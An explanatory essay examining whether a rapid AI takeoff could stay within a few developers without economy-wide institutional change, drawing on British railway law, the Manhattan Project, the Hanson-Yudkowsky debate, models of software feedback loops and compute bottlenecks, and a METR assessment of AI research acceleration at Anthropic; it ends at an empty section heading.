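# Whether an AI takeoff inside a few firms could bypass economy-wide institutional change

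## What it would mean for a takeoff to bypass institutional change

World economic growth has sped up sharply at least twice. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, roughly estimates that output hardly grew before farming, grew perhaps 0.1% a year after it, and passed 1% a year during the industrial revolution. New laws and new kinds of organisation came with the industrial speed-up. Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) expect another jump, and some of them think it could happen mostly inside a few companies and their data centres. The question is whether those companies could do this under existing laws, or whether their need for electricity, land, customers and public consent would involve the rest of society.

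A *takeoff* is a period in which AI capability, or the output it produces, grows much faster than before. A *contained takeoff* uses only what a few AI developers and their compute suppliers own or can buy under existing law. *Compute* means the chips, and the running time on them, that developers use to train, test and operate AI systems.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes institutions as "the established ways we organize knowledge, work, and governance". These include laws, public bodies and the settled organisational practices that govern how people work, trade and decide. *Institutional change* means creating or rewriting these across the economy. A developer that rebuilds its own research team around AI does not meet this definition, because it has changed only its own practices.

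*Institutional engagement* means that governments, courts, communities or workers use powers they already have, whether or not any rules change. A county engages, for example, when it refuses a data centre under its existing zoning code. This is less than institutional change, such as a legislature setting up a new licensing system for AI. Engagement could slow or stop a takeoff even if the takeoff needed no institutional change.

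### Railways and enabling law

The main reason to expect institutions to matter is that using a new technology often requires rights that nobody yet has. *Property Rights and Parliament in Industrializing Britain* (Bogart and Richardson, 2010) describes how Britain entered the eighteenth century with property rules that made it very hard to put land to new uses. At their peak, family settlements tied up at least a quarter of the land in England, and perhaps three quarters. The holder of a settled estate could seldom sell or mortgage it, and an heir could sue over a felled wood or a new mine. Towns and parishes had no clear power to make an owner sell land for a road or canal, so a single owner could hold out for an exorbitant price. Parliament dealt with these problems one petition at a time, passing Acts that freed particular estates, enclosed particular villages, or created bodies to build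 and run particular pieces of infrastructure.

Railway builders needed an Act of Parliament when their private rights over the land were not enough. The barrister Frederick Walford's *Summary of the Law of Railways* (second edition, preface dated 1846) treats some railways as matters of common law and others as created by statute. A landowner could lay rails on his own ground without asking Parliament, or across a neighbour's ground under a wayleave, a right of way that sellers and lessors in the north of England often kept for themselves. Courts read these rights narrowly. In one case, lessors had kept the mines beneath their land and the right to make "waggon ways" across the surface. The court held that they could build a line to get the minerals out, but not one to carry goods in general.

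Private bargains of this kind could produce a colliery line, but a public railway between two cities had to cross the land of many owners, any of whom could refuse to sell. Bogart and Richardson explain that under an Act, the promoters first had to negotiate, and if that failed, they could go to a commission with power to compel a sale at a price it judged fair.

Promoters needed Parliament to form the company as well as to obtain the land. Tring Local History's *The Grand Junction Canal* states that in the canal age only a royal charter or a private Act could set up a joint-stock company, which raises capital by selling shares to the public. In 1844 Parliament let most companies register at an office instead, but the clause Walford reprints largely excluded railways that needed parliamentary authority from this system. The *North Metropolitan Railway Act 1866* still incorporated a list of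 subscribers as a company with power to buy and hold land.

Requiring this sort of permission gave opponents a chance to object. When the Liverpool and Manchester line came before the Commons in 1825, Hansard records one member objecting that three canals already joined the two towns and that the railway would interfere with private property. It also records members discussing the following year how much extra horsepower a hill near Liverpool would require. The company got its Act in 1826, but it needed another, the *Liverpool and Manchester Railway Act 1832*, for a branch line.

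These Acts were *enabling law*, which an activity needs before it can happen. Railways soon had plenty of *constraining law* too, which limits or stops an activity. Walford gives a chapter to the Board of Trade's powers of supervision and the conditions that Parliament attached to future lines. The two kinds of law differ most when legislators do nothing, because promoters who lack an enabling law have to wait, while those who face only the prospect of a constraining law can carry on until somebody writes it. In the argument for a contained takeoff, AI developers are like the landowner with rails on his own ground, because they own or rent the chips, employ the staff, and need no Act of Parliament to train a better model.

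The railway case is better evidence that an industry can depend on new law than that it must wait long for it. Bogart and Richardson compared year-to-year changes in the number of Acts reorganising land with changes in interest rates and foreign trade. Parliament passed more of these Acts when borrowing became cheaper or trade grew, which made reorganising land more valuable. Acts on unrelated business that went through similar procedures, such as naturalisations, did not follow the same pattern. Bogart and Richardson conclude that Parliament met demand readily and at moderate cost, and that this "may have accelerated" Britain's rise. Their data end in 1830, before the great railway boom, and the study measures how Parliament responded to the economy rather than how much growth the Acts caused.

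### Capability, output and the world outside

"Bypassing institutions" can refer to what AI systems can do (capability), the value of the goods and services they produce (economic output), or their effect on how people in the outside world live, work, fall ill or come to harm.

In medicine, a new capability, the economic output from it and the benefit to patients can arrive at very different times. Suppose an AI system designs a drug that would cure a disease. The developer has the new capability as soon as the design is finished. The work adds to economic output when a drug company pays for it. Patients have to wait until the drug has gone through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues, who regard AI as a transformative but in many ways normal technology, expect such delays to be typical, with the pace depending more on human and organisational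 change than on capability.

The essay from 80,000 Hours describes the most fully contained version of a takeoff. In its scenario, daily life looks much the same while 10 million digital researchers in a data centre improve the algorithms they run on. Less than a year later there are 300 million AIs, each smarter than a human. This is growth in capability. To explain growth in output, the essay turns to robots, because extra thinking stops helping once everyone has as much of it as they can use. It cites modelling by Epoch AI, a research group, in which general-purpose robots that cost under $10,000 each push growth in total output to 30% a year. The result depends heavily on the assumption that robots can replace human workers in nearly everything. This growth would also require factories, solar farms and chip plants outside the data centre, which need sites, permits and power lines.

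The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho doubts that output would take off by itself even then. He argues that without suitable measures, including competition policy and changes to political institutions, there may be no AI-driven growth takeoff, and the resulting inequality would be greater than any so far. Even if he is right about output, his argument leaves open whether capability could take off inside a laboratory.

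### The five premises

Five premises make up the case that a takeoff could bypass institutional change:

1. AI can do the research that improves AI.
2. This can go far on compute that a developer controls.
3. A few firms can produce large output without wide reorganisation elsewhere.
4. Existing law permits it.
5. No outside party whose cooperation the developers need will withhold it in time to slow them.

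The five premises support two conclusions. The *weak conclusion* is that capability can take off without economy-wide institutional change. It depends on every premise except the one about large output, since a model can improve a great deal before its developer sells anything new. The *strong conclusion* is that much economic activity can also take off without such change, and it depends on all five.

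The strong conclusion also depends more on the premises about law and outside cooperation. A legal system that lets a company train a model may not let the model prescribe drugs or drive a lorry. The weak conclusion requires cooperation mainly from chip makers, electricity suppliers, data centre owners and governments. Large output also requires it from customers, workers and voters. The words "in time" matter because a government that objects only after the systems exist may change what happens next, but has not stopped capability from taking off.

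An argument with this many premises is less likely to be true than it seems when each one sounds plausible. Someone who thinks each premise has an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give the weak conclusion about 41% and the strong one about 33%. But the premises are not independent, because what happens inside the laboratories also affects the politics. If AI research can go a long way on chips that a developer already has, outsiders have less time to notice and fewer things to refuse, which makes the premise about their cooperation more plausible. If progress needs a steady supply of new chips, the developer also needs more land, power and suppliers, and somebody could refuse to provide any of these.

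### From Good to Hanson and Yudkowsky

The idea of a contained takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in a 1965 paper imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Factories, customers and laws play no part in the argument. It works if design is the main constraint, but is much weaker if someone still has to manufacture what the machine designs. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, starts from Good's passage and distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production,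 which involve progressively more outside firms.

The economist Robin Hanson was an early critic of the idea that one project could pull away from everyone else. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) grouped a "local singularity" with space colonies and private law as dreams of a future in which some part of the world hardly depends on the rest. He argued that the worldwide division of labour had made people rich and that they would not soon give it up.

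In late 2008 Hanson debated the subject at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought a local takeoff was likely. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their blog posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. The firm sells almost nothing and keeps its improvements to itself, using them to make its own toolmakers more productive until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement among tools had ever substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

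Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who developed the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and by 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Despite this long head start on some of the most important tools of the century, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without displacing any competitors. Hanson argued that an effective tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

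Yudkowsky emphasized what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought recursivity, along with early wins making later wins easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. His reply has some force, because people with better tools in 1968 still had to make the improvements themselves, at human speed, whereas under the first of the five premises AI would do that work. But it doesn't answer the objection that a sealed-off developer would have to generate thousands of small insights for itself.

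The outcome also depends heavily on whether information leaks. Hanson thought that farming and industry had spread their gains more evenly than earlier transitions mainly because information had become harder to contain. A later essay, *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, applies this to AI. A single winner is unlikely if projects share or license their algorithms, but if they keep them secret, the leading project could at some point have a large advantage over its nearest rival.

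Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether one project would outrun the others, not whether institutions would have to change. Four or five developers could copy each other's ideas, buy from the same chip makers and stay roughly level for years. Hanson would then be right that no single project had won, but the takeoff could still be contained within those firms. Conversely, a lone developer far in the lead might be unable to add another data centre without a change in the law. Yudkowsky did make a point close to the fifth premise when he noted that other people worried about "trust-busting", in which rivals or society at large try to cap a winner's power, and that its success would depend on how well they monitored and how fast they enforced.

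Hanson's later summary of the local scenario, which Muehlhauser quotes, complicates any clear split between capability and outside effects. In it, a small team's AI becomes better than the rest of the world at key tasks "of theft or innovation". Selling an innovation requires a buyer and usually a good deal of law, while theft requires neither, so some harms could occur outside the data centre long before most of the benefits.

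### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is an apparent precedent for a contained takeoff. A closed organisation produced a decisive new capability in under three years, while most people carried on with the war unaware of it.

The Manhattan Project still needed land and workers from the wider country. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, the Army's engineers searched the country for three rural sites, and the federal government took them under the Second War Powers Act of 1942 by eminent domain, the power to acquire private land without the owner's consent. Some residents had 30 days to leave and received little for their homes, and Native Americans lost access to their traditional lands. The site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 59,000 acres, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Army was already at work there when President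 Roosevelt authorised the project on December 28, 1942. About 3,000 people in eastern Tennessee lost their homes, the Nuclear Museum reports, and the project went on to employ more than 600,000 workers across the country. At Hanford, in Washington State, the builders recruited from all over the United States but were still short of labour in 1943, according to Atomic Archive.

By the definitions above, this was not a contained takeoff, because the project took land from owners who had not agreed to sell. Whether it bypassed institutional change is harder to say. The power to take land was old. The Department of Justice lists a 1903 case in which the federal government had used it to produce war materials. The 1942 Act was new, but it was a general wartime measure, not a law about atomic bombs. The capability did arrive before the institutions built to govern it, since Congress did not set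 up the Atomic Energy Commission until 1946, after the bombs had been dropped.

The project is better described as a product of the state that bypassed the public. It needed very little institutional change because it could draw on extraordinary existing powers, including an army, a wartime treasury and the right to evict people. Secrecy made it look self-sufficient. A private AI developer also has secrecy, but it lacks those powers and has to buy what the Army could take. If it asked a government to seize land for a data centre, or to order a utility to serve it ahead of other customers, its takeoff would no longer be contained within the firm, even if few people knew what its models could do.

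## Whether AI research can improve itself on one firm's compute

The case for a takeoff contained within a few firms starts with AI research that can improve itself inside one company. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a bold version of this case: regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine or law, but once models can automate AI research, "that's enough" to set off intense feedback loops.

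That claim combines the first two premises, about automated AI research and a developer's own compute. Both depend on how research progresses when the number of researchers grows enormously but the number of chips does not.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI takes over. In the software feedback loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and other software, and the better AI then improves them further, with no new chips. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research done at semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories and do the mining and transport that supply them.

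| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow | Countries most likely to be involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | About 50% | 10^12 times | United States |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing new chips: many months | About 65% alone, 75% with software | A further 10^6 times | Also Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
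| Chip production | Building factories: years | About 80% alone, 90% with the other two | A further 10^5 times, using energy captured on Earth | Also China and the Gulf states |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the odds leave out regulation and conflict. "Accelerates" means that each doubling comes sooner than the last. The room to grow is measured in *effective compute*, in which halving the chips an algorithm needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

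The loops would probably start in the order shown. Software research happens entirely on computers, and developers can observe their own staff doing it. Chip researchers work at other companies, often teach their skills through apprenticeship, and have to test their ideas in the physical world. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

The loop that a developer could run alone is therefore the least likely to accelerate. The production loop is more likely to, because robots that can build everything a factory needs can also build more robots, so doubling the inputs roughly doubles the output. But it requires sites, power and suppliers in many countries. The chip technology loop falls between the two. It may need no new factories, but it needs the cooperation of a few companies that no AI developer controls.

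Forethought estimates how far software could improve by comparing AI with people. It supposes that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 computing operations to train, while a human uses roughly 10^24 in learning up to adulthood. Matching human efficiency would be a 100,000-fold improvement, and Forethought guesses that a further ten-million-fold improvement might be possible, though there is very little evidence for that guess. If effective compute keeps translating into ability as it has recently, the two improvements together would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, software improves rapidly by a factor of about 1,000, and then progress slows until better or more numerous chips arrive.

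### When the software loop accelerates

A developer that can train a leading model can also run a great many copies of it, because training takes far more computing than running a copy. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. The second premise is plausible only because one company's chips could then supply more research labour than the whole field now has. But if the first capable systems had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

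As this workforce grows, ideas also get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate the two effects with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. Efficiency would in theory become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would prevent this in practice.

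Which of these outcomes occurs depends on a number Eth and Davidson call *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more researchers. If research input is proportional to efficiency, and researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's work, each doubling has twice as many researchers available as the last and takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time.

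Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden that r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. If the first takes a month, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take a little over six months. At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, so if the first again takes a month, three doublings take about a year and the fourth takes almost two years more. Even at 0.4, the eightfold improvement in the first year might be enough to matter politically.

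The estimates of r come mostly from data on human researchers. Epoch AI compared growth in the number of researchers with growth in efficiency. Eth and Davidson report its central estimates as 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raised the likely range to 1–4 to allow for new abilities as well as efficiency, then lowered it to 0.5–2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing.

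Past research inputs are poorly measured. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that a count of papers on language misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from image recognition. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies misses what those companies learn from universities. If research grew more slowly outside the companies than inside them, total input grew less than the company figures show, and the true r is higher than an estimate based on those figures.

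Training time is another obstacle. Training a new model takes three months, which a smooth curve with doublings every few days doesn't account for. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. A 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. Developers could also improve existing models without training new ones from scratch. So they expect training time to delay an acceleration more than prevent it, though this depends on each training run being shorter than the last.

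### Experiments and the supply of chips

A larger obstacle is that AI researchers need chips to run experiments. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They note that, of the fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, both at around three to four times a year. This match suggests that experiments have driven some of the progress, but it doesn't show whether more thinking could have replaced them. If it could not, a developer with millions of AI researchers would soon have to wait for more chips, which would depend on the semiconductor industry and its suppliers.

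The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. The usual formula, applied to AI research with equal weight on both inputs, is:

R = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is the pace of research, K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour, human or artificial, all relative to today. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the compute term limits how high R can go. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes √(KL), which rises without limit as L grows.

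Erdil and Barnett had no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, with compute fixed, ten times the labour gives about 2.4 times the research, and unlimited labour gives about 5 times. If σ were 1, ten times the labour would give 3.2 times.

| Elasticity (σ) | Research pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
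|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

Different elasticities imply similar research output at ten times the labour but hugely different output at a thousand times. A developer that had just expanded its research labour tenfold would struggle to tell an elasticity of 0.9 from one of 1, even though only 0.9 implies a ceiling on output. Early experience with AI researchers may therefore reveal little about how far AI research can improve itself.

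The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes about two thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. At an elasticity of 0.7, giving compute that weight lowers the ceiling from 5 to about 2.6.

Erdil and Barnett conclude that a software-only takeoff would fizzle before efficiency had improved tenfold. This does not follow from the elasticity alone, which limits the speed of research, not the total improvement. The total also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Together, the two effects slow progress, because once research reaches its maximum pace, each doubling of efficiency still needs more work than the last.

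The problem remains even at an elasticity of 1. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, with compute at two thirds of spending, doubling labour alone contributes only a third as much as doubling everything. This divides their estimates of r by three, putting them all below 1. Their figures for OpenAI's staff, spending and efficiency imply an r of about 0.96 before this adjustment and 0.32 after it. At 0.32, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. The adjustment does not apply to Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, because that figure already refers to cognitive input alone.

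### Replies and newer estimates

Davidson answered the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of σ for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the speed-up at somewhere between 2 and 100 times. Davidson gives several reasons why AI research might be less constrained. The estimates mostly cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas a takeoff would change it by factors of thousands. They usually cover only a year or so, before firms have reorganised to use the extra workers, and longer-run estimates tend to be higher. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every colleague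 were as good as the best one.

Davidson's most important reply is that research depends on the number of experiments, which can grow even if the number of chips does not. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. One objection is that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which also keep growing. Davidson responds that software progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips and so reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run.

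Davidson also argues that the low ceilings are implausible, since abundant researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop failing runs early and design better tests. This judgement is based on conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic can reject it. Davidson estimates that the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which would leave the early stages of a takeoff mostly unaffected. Even so, Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

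Data from AI companies have not settled the matter. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 2014–2024 data on staff numbers, wages and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They measured how much the ratio of compute to staff rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A large rise would suggest that firms can easily substitute one for the other. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which is high enough to remove the ceiling.

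Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. Compute had become cheaper, but frontier models had grown so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing. With any elasticity below 1, a software-only takeoff would be possible only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier to find that even a constant human workforce could keep accelerating progress. They consider this fairly implausible.

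These results come from 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would matter little. If the ratio changed, it could badly distort the second estimate, because the number of near-frontier experiments would have changed too. Neither result is strong enough to settle the disagreement between Davidson and the sceptics.

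*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) treats the need for large experiments as central to whether a takeoff like this could happen. According to the copy of the essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum, the largest past advances in AI needed a lot of compute and could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions. A reader replied there that developers had first found three of the biggest, including the transformer design behind today's language models, in runs about ten million times smaller than current frontier training. These claims are compatible, because a method can show promise in a small test and deliver most of its benefit at a large scale. A developer short of chips would need small tests to predict which methods will do so. Eth and Davidson cite one encouraging case, in which OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than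 a thousandth of the compute.

Prediction may not be enough if a developer lacks the chips to use the algorithms it finds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that past algorithms improved large models more than small ones, by about 2.5 times a year at the frontier and 1.5 times at small scale. In an extreme version, once better algorithms need more training compute than is available, capability stagnates until more chips arrive. But researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to have more compute every year. AI researchers with a fixed supply might look for different methods and find them.

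Compute would not stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which a developer sells better AI and spends the revenue on more chips. This is compatible with a contained takeoff because it can happen without any visible change in the wider economy, though new data centres need sites and electricity. Steady percentage growth in compute would keep progress going, but it would not turn a fading software loop into an accelerating one.

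### Partial automation

Much of this theory starts at the point where AI can do all AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines the period before that, when some tasks still require people. Older models treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year students could outperform a field's best scientist. Tadepalli instead divides AI progress into capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) and efficiency (the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute).

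Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same chips over more tasks, so each task gets less compute. Each kind of progress has its own r, and the smaller of the two determines whether the loop accelerates.

Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, using METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate is barely above the threshold of 1, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. An accelerating loop appears in 49% of the simulations. This does not answer Erdil and Barnett's argument, because the model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers and leaves out experiments and training. The 49% is therefore the chance that AI labour could sustain the loop if neither became a bottleneck.

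Cunningham and colleagues start from the current state of AI research. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate that the loop becomes self-sustaining if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic engineers have reported becoming about four times as productive with AI, which averages to about 9% per point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising, in which case the 9% average understates the latest value.

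The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a higher estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, in which efficiency improves tenfold a year. If only that figure changed, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the loop would already be sustaining itself. Research effort has probably also grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. Tadepalli likewise finds that the speed of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than everything else combined. The loop never accelerates in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it accelerates in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

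An acceleration could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the compute, eliminating the compute used by the process AI can improve only doubles overall efficiency. Some software is also close to a natural limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. AI might therefore produce rapid progress on the parts of training that are easiest to test, followed by a slowdown when the other parts become the bottleneck.

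### Data and feedback from real use

A developer may need data from outside as well as chips, which is a modern version of Hanson's point about small insights from users. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data, including better filtering of web text and the expensive examples used in the later stages of training. If Millidge is right, a million AI researchers could run out of useful data while they still had spare chips.

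Forethought replies that developers can generate all the data they need to automate AI research. This research leaves a detailed record on the company's own computers, and much of it produces a quick, measurable result. An AI system can change a training method, train a small model and check whether its performance improved, with no customer involved. Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious, but they note that AI could help produce data for later training and design the practice tasks on which models learn by trial and error, but they expect filtering web text to give only a one-time gain. They also cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely.

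The reply is most convincing for tasks that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which affect economic output. The software loop needs only narrow capabilities. AI could become far better at optimising code and training models while improving slowly at less well-defined work because data is scarce. They think this uneven acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one, with rapid progress in software and mathematics and much less in fields where success is hard to measure.

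The data objection therefore counts more against the strong conclusion than against the weak one. If AI took off only in AI research, software and mathematics, that would still be a takeoff in capability, but it would not by itself enable AI to run hospitals or construction firms. This limit may not last, because an AI that is good only at research could discover a way for models to learn new work from very few examples. Nobody knows whether narrow systems could find such a method, or whether finding it would require experience of the outside world.

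Needing outside data does not necessarily make a takeoff less contained, because developers can read published research and hire specialist companies to supply data under ordinary contracts. Some feedback, such as clinical trial results, is slow however much a developer pays.

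## How much AI is speeding up research inside developers

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, staff of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, examined internal data at Anthropic, the leading AI developer that makes the Claude models. They asked whether the models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports their findings, although Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence.

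Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It worked from their test scores and from conversations with staff who could explain them.

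### A doubling in the pace of progress

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These are tasks whose results a computer or another model can grade. The team would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

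The interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would leave hardly any speed-up to explain, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow. The benchmarks are now close to saturated, which makes further gains harder to measure.

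The case for a lasting change depends heavily on models the public has never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Scores from newer internal models make that explanation less plausible, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated these models by when each became available to most Anthropic employees. This is *internal deployment*, in which a company uses its own system before releasing it or without ever releasing it.

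### What METR credits to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace has doubled and the gain is split proportionally, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. METR called its guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors probably had a large influence in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure.

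The interviews support more than one explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models. That removes the most obvious rival explanation, since larger training runs usually produce better models.

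AI was still mostly assisting people. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it soon could. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

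Readers cannot check that last finding because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it withheld the material because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

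METR disclosed two other limits on its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The judgement that the pace has doubled is therefore better informed than it could be from the published index alone, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

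### The companies' own figures

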